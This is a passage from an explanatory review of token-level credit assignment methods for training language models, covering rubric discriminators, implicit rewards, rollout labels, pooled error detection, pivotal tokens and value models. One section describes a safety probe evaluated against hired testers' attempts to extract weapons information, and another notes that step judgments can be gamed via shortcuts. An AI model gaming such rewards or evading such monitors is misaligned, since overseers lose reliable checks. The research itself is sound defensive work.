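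The method adds a discriminator, a model that reads one requirement and one answer and estimates how relevant each token is to that requirement. It learned from 62,714 answers, including some that another model had edited just enough to break a single rule. A language model labelled the relevant tokens according to a fixed scheme:

- If a requirement concerns the whole answer, such as its tone or length, every token is relevant.
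- If the answer must contain something, the tokens that supply it are relevant. If it is missing, no token is.
- If the answer must avoid something, the offending tokens are relevant. If there are none, no token is.

During training, each token's relevance to a requirement counts as positive if the answer meets that requirement and negative if it doesn't. The method subtracts the answer's average from these values, divides by their standard deviation, and averages the results over all the requirements to get each token's advantage. It then adds half of this token advantage to the usual advantage for the whole answer.

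Suppose a ten-token answer contains one forbidden word with a relevance of 1, and the other tokens have a relevance of 0. The forbidden word gets an advantage of −3 and every other token gets +0.33. In an answer of 101 tokens, the same word would get −10. The penalty thus depends on the length of the answer, and breaking a trivial requirement can produce as large a penalty as breaking a vital one.

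The table compares four ways of weighting tokens when training Qwen3-4B. For each of four tests, it shows the percentage of prompts on which the model met every requirement.

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 |
| Equal | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 |
| Discriminator with simpler labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 |
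| Discriminator with the full scheme | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 |

The full scheme came first in every test, though its lead on AdvancedIF was tiny. The simpler labels, from a prompt that just asked for the most relevant passages, did worse than equal weights in two of the four tests. So token weights can help, but the benefit depends on the quality of the labels.

The discriminator still can't mark omissions, because a missing word has no token. When an answer should start with "My Answer:" but starts with "Answer:", the discriminator gives every token a relevance near zero, and the model can learn anything useful only from the reward for the whole answer. Dividing by the standard deviation could magnify meaningless differences among these near-zero scores, unless the software prevents it. Dropped conditions were the most common omission in the air traffic control tests, so this gap could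 matter a great deal for safety.

### What a marking model inherits

A model trained to mark text will probably overlook whatever its training labels overlook, such as missing conditions, and it may do so across millions of answers. Tests can fail to reveal the problem when their labels come from models similar to those that produced the training labels. Min and colleagues took their math test labels from GPT-5 and o3 and used other models for the training labels, partly to make the test fairer. But the two models with the most influence on the training labels, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, also come from OpenAI, so all four may share some mistakes.

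Min and colleagues asked people to check the labels, and the raters gave the labels 4.63 out of 5 for math and science and 4.55 for code. These scores are some evidence that the marked passages contain errors. They are weaker evidence that the models found every error, because the raters judged finished marks instead of making their own. The raters also had help from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

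Direct comparisons with human marks give mixed results. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), a language model marked the words that made sentences ungrammatical and reached an F1 of 0.88 against human marks. The researchers had refined its prompt using 30 hand-labelled examples, so the score may be too high if it comes from the same sentences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a process reward model, trained without human step labels, on the harder task of finding the first wrong step in math solutions. Its F1 ranged from 39.8 to 58.3 percent across four sets of problems, 8 to 13 points better than the same base model used as a judge. Step labels estimated from sampled continuations also match human labels poorly, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026).

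Reward models trained directly on human marks also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues' relevance model agreed with annotators on 69.6 percent of sentence parts, and their factuality model agreed on 77.8 percent of sentences. The researchers examined 20 of the relevance model's errors, and all of them concerned background information, which one reader might find helpful and another might consider padding. The model trained on overall preferences predicted people's choices only 57.2 percent of the time, not far above chance. This supports the idea that models learn more easily from narrow questions about specific passages than from broad ones.

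*Rubrics to Tokens* reports no comparison between its labels and human marks. Its evidence for the labels is that training with them works better, but DeepSeek-V3 judges the less mechanical requirements during training, and another language model scores AdvancedIF. The gains on IFEval are more convincing because simple programs can check many of its requirements.

A detector trained to mark errors can also do worse on new material. TokenHD's detector was trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to math problems. Its F1 was 64.6 percent on that model's solutions to 500 test problems, but 41.4 on Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions to the same problems. On GPT-4o-mini's solutions to two sets of programming problems, it scored 49.4 and 41.3. Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the programming scores to 73.6 and 70.2, but the score on Gemini's math solutions rose only to 42.5, so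 more varied training examples don't always solve the problem.

### From marks to stakes

Even perfect error marks would not measure stakes. Lightman and colleagues' labels put an error in the last decimal place in the same category as a reversed inequality, and the TokenHD rubric has no severity levels. Correct tokens with high stakes would also go unmarked, such as "week" in the correct methotrexate prescription.

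*Rubrics to Tokens* comes closer, because its discriminator marks the tokens that satisfy a requirement as well as those that break one. Given the requirement "state how often to take the drug", it could pick out "once a week" in a correct answer about methotrexate. But the method would still give that requirement no more weight than one about tone, and someone who knows the drug would have to write the requirement.

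## The case for learning the weights from outcomes

Experts and annotators can weight or mark a word only if they recognise that it is important. A learning procedure can use outcomes to find such words without their help. If patients who read "once a day" often end up in hospital and patients who read "once a week" rarely do, the procedure can connect the harm to the word "day", even if no pharmacist had listed it.

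Results are also quick to check and leave less room for opinion. A program can check the final answer to a math problem in a moment, whereas Wu and colleagues' annotators spent about six minutes on each question. It is easier to tell which words matter from thousands of results than from one, because the same steps and phrases recur in good and bad answers. A step that often appears in both is probably harmless, while one that appears only in failures is suspect. If the recorded result is the harm an answer caused, the weights could reflect stakes as well as errors.

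The hard part is dividing credit for one result among hundreds of tokens. Most research on this uses math problems, where the result is a right or wrong final answer.

### Implicit rewards

One way to divide the result comes free with a common training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs. It assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards:

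P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9.

DPO needs no separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward by comparing the model in training with a reference model, usually a copy from before the training:

r(answer) = β · log( p(answer) / p⁰(answer) )

Here p is the trained model's probability for the answer, p⁰ is the reference model's, and β sets the scale. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The reward therefore splits into one term per token:

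r(answer) = Σₜ β · log( pₜ / pₜ⁰ )

Each term is that token's implicit reward. It is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if training made it less likely.

Suppose two answers about methotrexate differ only in the last word. The reference model gives "week" a probability of 0.6 and "day" 0.3, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.05. With β at 1, "week" has an implicit reward of log 1.5, or 0.41, and "day" has log 1/6, or −1.79. The difference of 2.2 corresponds to a predicted 90 percent chance that people will prefer the answer with "week". The other words are the same in both answers and cancel out, so the last word accounts for the entire difference, even though the only label was a preference between whole answers.

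Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what these terms mean when training has worked perfectly:

β · log( pₜ / pₜ⁰ ) = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

In this equation, rₜ is the token's own reward, and Vₜ and Vₜ₊₁ are the expected future reward before and after the token. The right-hand side is a version of the token's advantage that includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the sum over a whole answer, every V between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. Many ways of splitting the reward among tokens therefore give the same total, and preferences alone don't determine which split is right.

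To test whether the split picks out mistakes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The implicit rewards changed at the altered words and hardly anywhere else. The researchers present this as an early qualitative sign that the model can assign credit, but they don't report how often it works.

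Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned implicit rewards into token weights in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*. They trained a small model with DPO on part of a dataset and used it to score every token in the full set. They kept the highest-scoring 30 percent of tokens in each preferred answer and the lowest-scoring 30 percent in each rejected one. They then trained another model on those tokens alone, so each token had a weight of 1 or 0. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks, and the small model's scores could be used to train a model 16.8 times its size.

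Their proof assumes that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, but harm may not add up this way. With a linear score for air traffic instructions, correct frequencies can make up for a missing altitude, and a sum of token rewards has the same weakness. The weakness is less severe here because a log ratio has no lower limit, so one very bad token can outweigh many good ones.

The reward can also be learned without preference pairs. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) defined the reward by the same log ratio but trained it to predict whether each solution to a math problem was right or wrong. They then used the rewards for individual steps as a process reward model (PRM). It picked better answers than a PRM trained on step labels from sampled continuations, although collecting those labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training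 an outcome model. Adding the step labels to their model's training didn't improve it further.

However, choosing a good answer doesn't require finding the exact error in a bad one. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that training constrains only the sum of the token rewards, so a formatting habit could receive credit that belongs to the reasoning. Length can also distort the sum. *LaSeR* (2025) found that, across 32 attempts at one competition problem, longer attempts tended to have higher total rewards, although wrong solutions are generally longer than right ones.

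Gao and colleagues' remedy is to train the score at every prefix, not just at the end, to predict the final result. A token's credit is then how much it changes that score. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, this raised F1 from 25.4 to 39.1 percent on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 math solutions in which people marked the first wrong step.

### Step labels from rollouts

A more direct approach is to stop after a step, have a model finish the solution several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. Each continuation is a rollout. Researchers turn the counts into labels in two ways:

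soft estimate = correct rollouts / all rollouts

hard estimate = 1 if at least one rollout is correct, otherwise 0

The table shows invented results for a four-step solution whose third step contains the first error. A strong model and a weak model each complete the solution eight times from every step.

| Step | True label | Strong model: correct rollouts | Soft | Hard | Weak model: correct rollouts | Soft | Hard |
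|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 7 | 0.88 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Correct | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong model repairs the error twice, so its hard labels put the first error at step 4, one step late. The weak model can't finish the problem even from a correct second step, so its hard labels put the first error at step 2, one step early.

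Rollouts are also expensive. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 extra completions. Yuan and colleagues argue that implicit rewards avoid this cost and may be more accurate as well. They prove that the running total of implicit rewards, up to any token, is

q = β · log E[ exp(r / β) ]

where r is the reward of a complete answer and the average is over the reference model's continuations. This value always lies between the average reward of the continuations, which corresponds to the soft estimate, and the highest reward, which corresponds to the hard one. Yuan and colleagues consider the soft estimate too low and the hard one too high, so they expect a value in between to be better.

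But the value can be very close to the maximum. If half the continuations have a reward of 1 and half have 0, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. With β at 0.05, the setting in the paper's experiments, the formula gives 0.97. The equation also holds for any pair of language models, however badly trained, so it can't show that the token rewards are accurate.

The main objection to rollouts is that they measure how likely the completing model is to succeed, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels from rollouts with human labels for solutions from seven Qwen models. The two agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, and solutions from larger models did not get better labels.

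How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly defines a step's quality as the chance of a correct final answer from that point. Reinforcement learning needs this quantity, since an advantage is a change in expected reward. Stakes also depend on whether someone will catch a mistake. An error that the model usually repairs is less serious while the model is still writing, but the model can't repair it once the patient has the finished directions.

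Researchers who want to find errors can correct the labels for the completing model's ability. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied how rollout labels go wrong on ProcessBench. Labels that put the error too early came mostly from questions the completing model rarely solved. With a strong Qwen model, labels that put the error too late came mostly from questions the model usually solved, which fits the idea that it was repairing errors.

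SCAN therefore divides each soft estimate, c, by the model's success rate when it starts the question from scratch, SC, and caps the result at 1:

corrected label = min( c / SC, 1 )

If a strong model solves a question 80 percent of the time from scratch and 60 percent of the time after a given step, the step gets a label of 0.75. It gets the same label with a weaker model whose rates are 40 and 30 percent.

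This division doesn't help with repaired errors, because a strong model's success rate may hardly fall after a mistake. For those, SCAN uses soft labels near the boundary. It finds the first step from which no rollout succeeds, gives the two steps before it their corrected soft labels, and labels all earlier steps 1. It also saves computation by running rollouts only on wrong solutions to questions that the model often gets right. With a small completing model, sampling took 6 percent as much computation as ordinary rollout labelling.

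A PRM trained on 197,000 of these solutions reached an average F1 of 59.1 percent on ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues measure the improvement from 19.9, the score of the same base model acting as a judge with no PRM training. A fairer baseline is a PRM trained from that base on ordinary rollout labels, which scored 28.9. A PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, so SCAN did slightly better without human step labels.

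*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* deals with repaired errors more directly. A language model reads each successful rollout, and those that succeeded by correcting the step being labeled no longer count as successes. This alone raised F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. The researchers then trained the PRM repeatedly, replacing labels that its own predictions strongly contradicted, which raised F1 to 57.4. The method works well, but it again relies on a judge's opinion, which outcome labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

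### Learning from a label on the whole

Other researchers skip the rollouts and treat the task as multiple-instance learning, a technique for data where only whole collections have labels. For example, a pathologist may label an entire tissue slide as cancerous without outlining the tumour. The collection is called a bag and its parts are called instances. The usual assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. A model scores the instances, a pooling function combines the scores into one prediction for the bag, and training compares that prediction with the bag's label.

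This suits text in which one bad passage spoils the whole. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) treats an answer as a bag of tokens and trains on the few tokens with the highest hallucination scores. *Safe responses matter* (2026) does something similar for harmful answers, but learns how much weight each token gets in the pooling.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning, on the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. The instances are prefixes of the solution. A prefix is positive if it contains an error, so every prefix after the first mistake is positive too. A process reward model (PRM) gives each prefix t an error probability, pₜ. The final answer determines the label for the whole solution.

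Jia and colleagues tried the obvious way to pool these probabilities, which is to take the highest one. The PRM's performance improved briefly and then collapsed. It gave nearly every prefix an error probability close to zero until the last step of a wrong solution, where the probability jumped. The PRM had in effect become an outcome reward model, because the last prefix contains the entire solution and a model can predict the label from it alone.

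Their alternative is a weighted average in which more suspicious prefixes get more weight:

score = Σₜ wₜ · pₜ,  where wₜ = exp(pₜ / α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ / α)

The temperature, α, controls how uneven the weights are. As α approaches 0, the score approaches the maximum, and as α grows, it approaches the plain average. The table gives the scores for a wrong four-step solution with its first error at step 3.

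| Error probabilities at steps 1 to 4 | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the end flagged) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything flagged) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training pushes the score of a wrong solution towards 1. With the maximum, flagging only the end already achieves this, so training doesn't push the model to flag the error earlier. With α at 1, flagging step 3 as well lowers the loss a lot. Flagging every step of a wrong solution would lower its loss even more, but correct solutions often begin in the same way and training pushes their scores towards 0, so the model learns not to flag correct beginnings.

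Jia and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they calculate each training update. Otherwise, a prefix that happened to look suspicious early on would get more weight, which would make it look even more suspicious. In one comparison, this precaution raised average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, only the correct labels for the prefixes minimise the expected loss, except on prefixes that never occur. They also prove that if the loss of a series of models approaches this minimum, the models' predictions approach the correct labels. A procedure given only final results could therefore learn where the errors are.

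The proof assumes that correct prefixes sometimes lead to correct solutions. Specifically, for any group of correct prefixes, the chance of finding one in a wrong solution is at most a fixed multiple, M, of the chance of finding one in a correct solution. If a correct step appeared only in failed solutions, no outcome could show that it was correct. In medicine, a sound warning that appeared only in otherwise dangerous answers would cause the same problem.

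The labels for whole solutions must also be accurate, but models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To test how much this matters, Jia and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the correct solutions in one training set with flawed ones still labeled "correct". Average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

The theorem describes the best possible model, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee training will find that model. The theorem also doesn't give a value for "small enough". The researchers set α to 1 in the main experiments, which limits the largest weight to about 2.7 times the smallest, and the paper doesn't show that the guarantee holds at that setting.

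### Results on ProcessBench

For the main test, Jia and colleagues used 445,000 solutions from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset whose step labels come from rollouts. They discarded the step labels and kept only the record of whether each final answer was right. They compared their PRM with five others, including OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to choose its rollouts, and PQM, which learns to rank steps by their chance of success. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench for two base models.

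| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout labels | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| Implicit rewards | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Softmax-weighted pooling | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The new method came first with both models, but its lead with the larger one is fragile. Jia and colleagues chose α by testing that model on one of ProcessBench's four problem sets. Without that set, the method averages 37.3 with the larger model, compared with 36.2 for PQM. Its lead with the smaller model is wider, at 36.0 compared with 29.8 for implicit rewards.

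Absolute performance is also modest. The larger PRM found the first error in 51 percent of faulty solutions to grade-school problems and 11 percent of those in the hardest set.

SCAN's score of 29.1 is 30 points below the one Ding and colleagues report. Jia and colleagues ran SCAN with a different completing model and started from Math-Shepherd's solutions. Either change could explain the gap, but the gap suggests that SCAN's labels still depend on the model that produces them, even after correction.

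In a second experiment with cleaner labels, Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions that people had marked step by step for Lightman and colleagues. They kept only whether each solution contained any error, not where the errors were. With α at 0.2, a PRM trained on these labels reached an average F1 of 64.3, close to the score of a PRM trained on every step label. On reasoning questions from 14 fields, including law and health, the scores were 46.0 without step labels and 49.5 with them.

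Lightman and colleagues' experiments did not show how much of the benefit of step labels came from locating the error and how much came from a more reliable verdict on the whole solution. These results suggest that a model given a reliable verdict can largely work out where the error is by itself. But such verdicts take a lot of work to produce, since they came from people or other annotators who had judged every step.

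The method needs some step labels too. Jia and colleagues needed solutions with known errors to find the best temperature, which was 1 in the main test, 0.2 with the cleaner labels and 0.03 on the questions from 14 fields.

Newer methods try other ways to derive step scores from results. *SPRM* (2026) estimates each step's marginal contribution to the result, an idea from cooperative game theory. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct, but only the final prediction is rewarded. The paper argues that this encourages honest checking when the model can't predict the result without following the steps. If a shortcut predicts the result just as well, the step judgments can be wrong without reducing the reward, much as with maximum pooling.

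### Detecting harm token by token

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a related loss for a safety task at Anthropic. The task is to stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it, which requires a judgment at every token, but the training labels cover only whole exchanges between a user and the model.

Their detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At each token it computes a number, zₜ, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm. A positive number means that the exchange looks harmful so far. The training loss is

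L = Σₜ wₜ · lossₜ,  where wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

and lossₜ compares the probe's prediction at token t with the label for the whole exchange. This is the same kind of weighted loss that Chang and colleagues used for air traffic control, except that the weights come from the probe's own predictions and change as it learns.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful. With equal weights, the loss would push the probe towards a harm probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. With the softmax weights, tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the opening a low harm probability with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. This suits the task because a single alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

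The temperature τ works like Jia and colleagues' α. When τ is near 0, only the most suspicious tokens count, and when it is very high, all tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1, but this makes the weights far more uneven than α = 1 does, because zₜ isn't limited to values from 0 to 1. A token with zₜ = 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with zₜ = −4.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts by hired testers to get dangerous information about weapons. It set the alarm threshold so that the probe would flag 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. Probes trained with neither the weighting nor the averaging let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A probe that used both and read every layer of the model missed about 1.4 percent of attacks, nearly matching a separate fine-tuned classifier while using a tiny fraction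 of the compute.

This is good evidence that labels on whole exchanges can train a useful detector. It is weaker evidence that the probe finds the harmful words, because an alarm anywhere in the exchange counted as a success. The labels also recorded another classifier's confidence that each exchange was harmful, rather than how much damage the exchange could do or what harm followed.

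## The case for changing the text and measuring the effect

A procedure that learns from outcomes can identify a token as a cause of failure when it only accompanies failure. A model may write "hmm" more often on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, but deleting "hmm" wouldn't make those problems easier. The direct way to find out whether a token affects the outcome is to replace it with another, let the model continue many times from each version, and compare the results.

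The experiment requires a way to check results, but no annotators or list of important items. It measures importance within one particular text, so "week" scores highly only where changing it makes a difference. It can also show that a token matters when nobody would have suspected it, such as an opening bracket.

### The measure and its cost

The usual measure is the change in the chance of success:

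effectₜ = p(success | prefix and tokenₜ) − p(success | prefix)

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the token's advantage. Rollouts supply the two probabilities, as they do for step labels.

In the earlier example, writing "subtract" raised a model's chance of solving a problem from 60 to 90 percent. An estimate of a probability p from n rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 rollouts from each prefix, the standard errors are 0.049 and 0.030, and the standard error of the difference is 0.057. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect is 0.30 ± 0.11, so the effect is clearly real. But if a token raises the chance only from 60 to 65 percent, the interval is 0.05 ± 0.13, which includes zero. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would take about 720 rollouts from each prefix.

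Running 100 rollouts after each token of a 1,000-token answer produces 100,000 continuations. They average about 500 tokens each, so scoring this one answer takes about 50 million tokens. Even if no token had any effect, testing each token at the 95 percent level would flag about 50 of them by chance.

### Forking paths

Much of this work builds on *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, by Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-3.5 write a response, always choosing the most probable next token. At each position, they took up to ten tokens with at least a 5 percent probability and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each continuation. They then weighted these answers by the probabilities of the tokens and continuations to estimate the chance of each final answer at every position.

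The researchers then looked for sudden changes. At each position, they measured the distance between the current chances and those at the start. They fitted straight segments to the resulting curve with a statistical model, which estimated how likely a break was at each token. The table shows how many answers had at least one break, or change point, with 90 percent confidence. Each task had about 30 questions.

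| Task | Answers with a change point |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice math problems | 30% |
| Grade-school math problems | 27% |
| Short stories with two possible endings | 7% |
| Keeping track of a flipped coin | 0% |

One question involved an American actress born on a certain date. For 33 tokens the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then the model wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year. In a math problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add a detail the solution didn't need.

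Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance that it was a change point. The slight correlation was positive, and many of the strongest change points were tokens to which the model had assigned high probability. These results are evidence against the obvious explanation that change points are unlikely tokens that threw the model off course.

The percentages in the table depend partly on the researchers' choices. The statistical model falsely detected many change points in curves that hardly moved, so the researchers tuned its noise setting by hand and added random noise to the curves. The analysis used about a million tokens per answer, which cost about $2 at the time. The number of change points was similar with 10 to 20 continuations instead of 30.

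In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) reduce the computation needed by testing only the positions where the model's next-token probabilities are most spread out. They substitute other likely tokens and count how often the final answer changes. This rules out positions where the choice of token doesn't affect the answer. For example, a model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's" when both lead to the same answer. However, the method can't find a decisive token to which the model gave a high probability.

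### Pivotal tokens in Phi-4

Microsoft used the same measure to produce training data for its Phi-4 model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method, called pivotal token search. It compares the chance of success at the two ends of a stretch of text. If the difference is below a threshold, the search stops there. Otherwise, it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each half, until only single tokens remain.

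If a 1,000-token answer contains one pivotal token and the others have no effect, the search needs about 12 estimates instead of 1,001. But if one token raises the chance of success and another in the same stretch lowers it by the same amount, the search can miss both.

In the report's main example, GPT-4o starts with a 31 percent chance of solving a math problem. The word "negative" raises the chance sharply, and the token "(a" soon lowers it again. The model still reaches the right answer, so ordinary DPO on the whole solution would also reinforce "(a". It would do so strongly, because the model had given that token a probability of only 0.12.

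Pivotal token search avoids this by creating preference pairs in which both answers share a prefix and each adds a single token. The first round of DPO for Phi-4 used about 250,000 pairs, mostly from multiple-choice questions, math and code. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole answers that GPT-4o had judged. The table gives the scores with each round alone and with both.

| Test | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Whole answers only | Both |
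|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Training on pivotal tokens helped most with reasoning, and training on whole answers helped most on ArenaHard, where a GPT-4 model is the judge. The table doesn't show how much the focus on single tokens contributed, because the two rounds also used different questions, answers and judgments. A fairer test would take the solutions from the pivotal-token round and train on them as whole-answer pairs.

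The *Phi-4 Technical Report* also notes that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model could solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. The search found a choice that helped Phi-4, but the same choice might make no difference to another model or to a student.

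### Which sentences steer the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so testing every token takes a great deal of computation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested sentences instead. They chose ten competition math problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

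They first tried an older method, which they call forced-answer importance. They stopped the model after each sentence, made it state a final answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times. A sentence counted as important if it changed the distribution of these answers. By this measure, sentences that carried out calculations mattered most.

Forced answers understate the importance of early decisions, because the model may be on the right path long before it can state the result. In one problem, the model had to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes three bits, while the other four digits take four each. The model counted four bits for every digit and got 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose steeply. The forced answers did not show this rise, since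 most of the calculation was still to come.

To measure a sentence's resampling importance, the researchers had the model continue to a final answer 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times with a new sentence written by the model at that point. They compared the two distributions of final answers using KL divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

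The new sentence often just rephrases the old one, however, so the comparison can understate the old sentence's effect. Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time after a certain sentence. Of 100 replacements, 80 mean the same thing and have the same success rate, while the other 20 lead to success 40 percent of the time. The average for all replacements is 80 percent, so the original sentence seems to add 10 percentage points, but it adds 50 when compared only with the replacements that say something different.

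Counterfactual importance therefore uses only replacements with a different meaning:

importance = KL( p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence) )

A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their vectors is below 0.8, the median in the data. This filter brings the measure closer to stakes, which also compare a token only with its alternatives. In the methotrexate example, "week" had high stakes but a small advantage.

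With the filter, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including those that went back to an earlier step, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same ten problems.

Arithmetic errors could still be harmful, because the experiment seldom tests what a wrong number would do. When the model rewrites a calculation, it usually produces a similar one. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

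They compared the results with two measures based on attention. One identifies sentences that certain attention heads focus on throughout the later text, and the other blocks attention to a sentence and records how the model's later predictions change. Both measures correlated positively with resampling's estimates of how sentences affect later ones, with averages of 0.22 and 0.20. The researchers consider the second figure substantial given the noise in the data, but both are too low to make attention a good substitute for resampling.

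### Estimating the effect with a value model

Training a value model to predict the chance of success from a prefix takes less compute than running new rollouts at each position. The effect of a token is then the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. This is difficult because the value model has to learn both what a right answer looks like and how the model that writes the answers is likely to continue.

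*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) supplies this information in the prompt. Before the value model scores a new attempt at a question, it reads other attempts at the same question, each labeled right or wrong. The share of right attempts indicates the chance of success at the start of a new attempt, and their content shows where the model that wrote them tends to go wrong. In training, this worked better than giving the value model the correct answer, which doesn't show how the other model tends to respond.

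The attempt being scored must not be among the examples. Otherwise, the value model could copy that attempt's result at every token, and every effect would be zero. The researchers confirmed this in a test.

Generating 32 attempts of 1,000 tokens takes 32,000 tokens, compared with 50 million for the full experiment, although training the value model takes additional compute. To check the predictions, Manvi and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each of nine points in 16 solutions. Their model had a lower squared error than an ordinary value model throughout: 0.08 instead of 0.17 in the first third of a solution, 0.12 instead of 0.29 in the middle, and 0.02 instead of 0.05 at the end.

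These errors are still large. A squared error of 0.12 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.35, which is larger than the effect of "subtract", though eight rollouts give only a noisy estimate to compare against. In the middle, the ordinary value model did worse than a model that always predicted 0.5, whose squared error could never exceed 0.25. Credit assignment, however, depends on the difference between neighbouring predictions, so errors common to both cancel out.

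Four traces show where the predicted value changes. In the first, the model gives a wrong answer of 1 to a geometry problem, then retracts it and writes 1/2, and the value rises. In the second, the value rises when the model abandons M = 6 and tries M = 9. In the third, the model uses a wrong formula, 12!/2¹¹, and the value drops there, before the final answer appears. In the fourth, the model writes that cos β − sin β is 1/2 when it should be 0, and the value drops at that equation. These examples don't show how often the predicted value changes at an error.

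Training results give stronger evidence. Manvi and colleagues used the predicted effects as token advantages to train Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 new solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three math tests.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 45.6 | 72.4 |
| GRPO (same advantage for every token) | 19.0 | 58.1 | 79.6 |
| Token effects from an ordinary value model | 11.5 | 47.8 | 71.5 |
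| Token effects from the in-context value model | 29.3 | 70.3 | 84.7 |

The comparison with GRPO is uneven because the value model had also learned from a large set of older solutions. But the ordinary value model had learned from the same set, so the last two rows are good evidence that better estimates of token effects improve training. Both rows come from one small model and cover only math.

### The result depends on which model continues

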